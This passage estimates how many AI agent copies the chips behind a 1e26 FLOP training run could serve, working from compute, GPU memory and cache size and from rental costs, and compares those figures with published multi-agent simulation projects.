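A common rule for splitting training compute between model size and data is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, a run of 1e26 FLOP would train a model with 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. If that took 1e7 seconds, or 116 days, the same chips could afterwards process 5.5 million tokens per second, enough to run 550,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. The chips for a run with a hundred times the compute and the same duration could run ten times as many copies, because each copy would need ten times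 as much computation per token.

This calculation counts only arithmetic, but memory would run out first. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the 1e26 run would need 25,000 H100s. If each group of 64 GPUs held one set of weights, the weights would take up 1.8 of the group's 5.1 terabytes of memory. The remaining memory would fit about 195 agents if each agent's cache were as large as for Llama 3.1 405B with 32,000 tokens of context. The whole cluster could then hold about 76,000 agents at once instead of 550,000. Each agent could write faster, up to about 40 tokens per second, because an H100 can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds. Smaller caches, or agents that often wait for tools, would raise the number of agents.

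Renting 25,000 H100s at $2 an hour costs about $440 million a year. That comes to $800 per agent with 550,000 agents and $5,800 per agent with 76,000. The $3,150 in the price example falls between these figures. Published projects have used a tiny fraction of this capacity. Konrad's had 59 agents and Agentopia had 100, and most of OASIS's million agents were idle or acting without the model at any moment.
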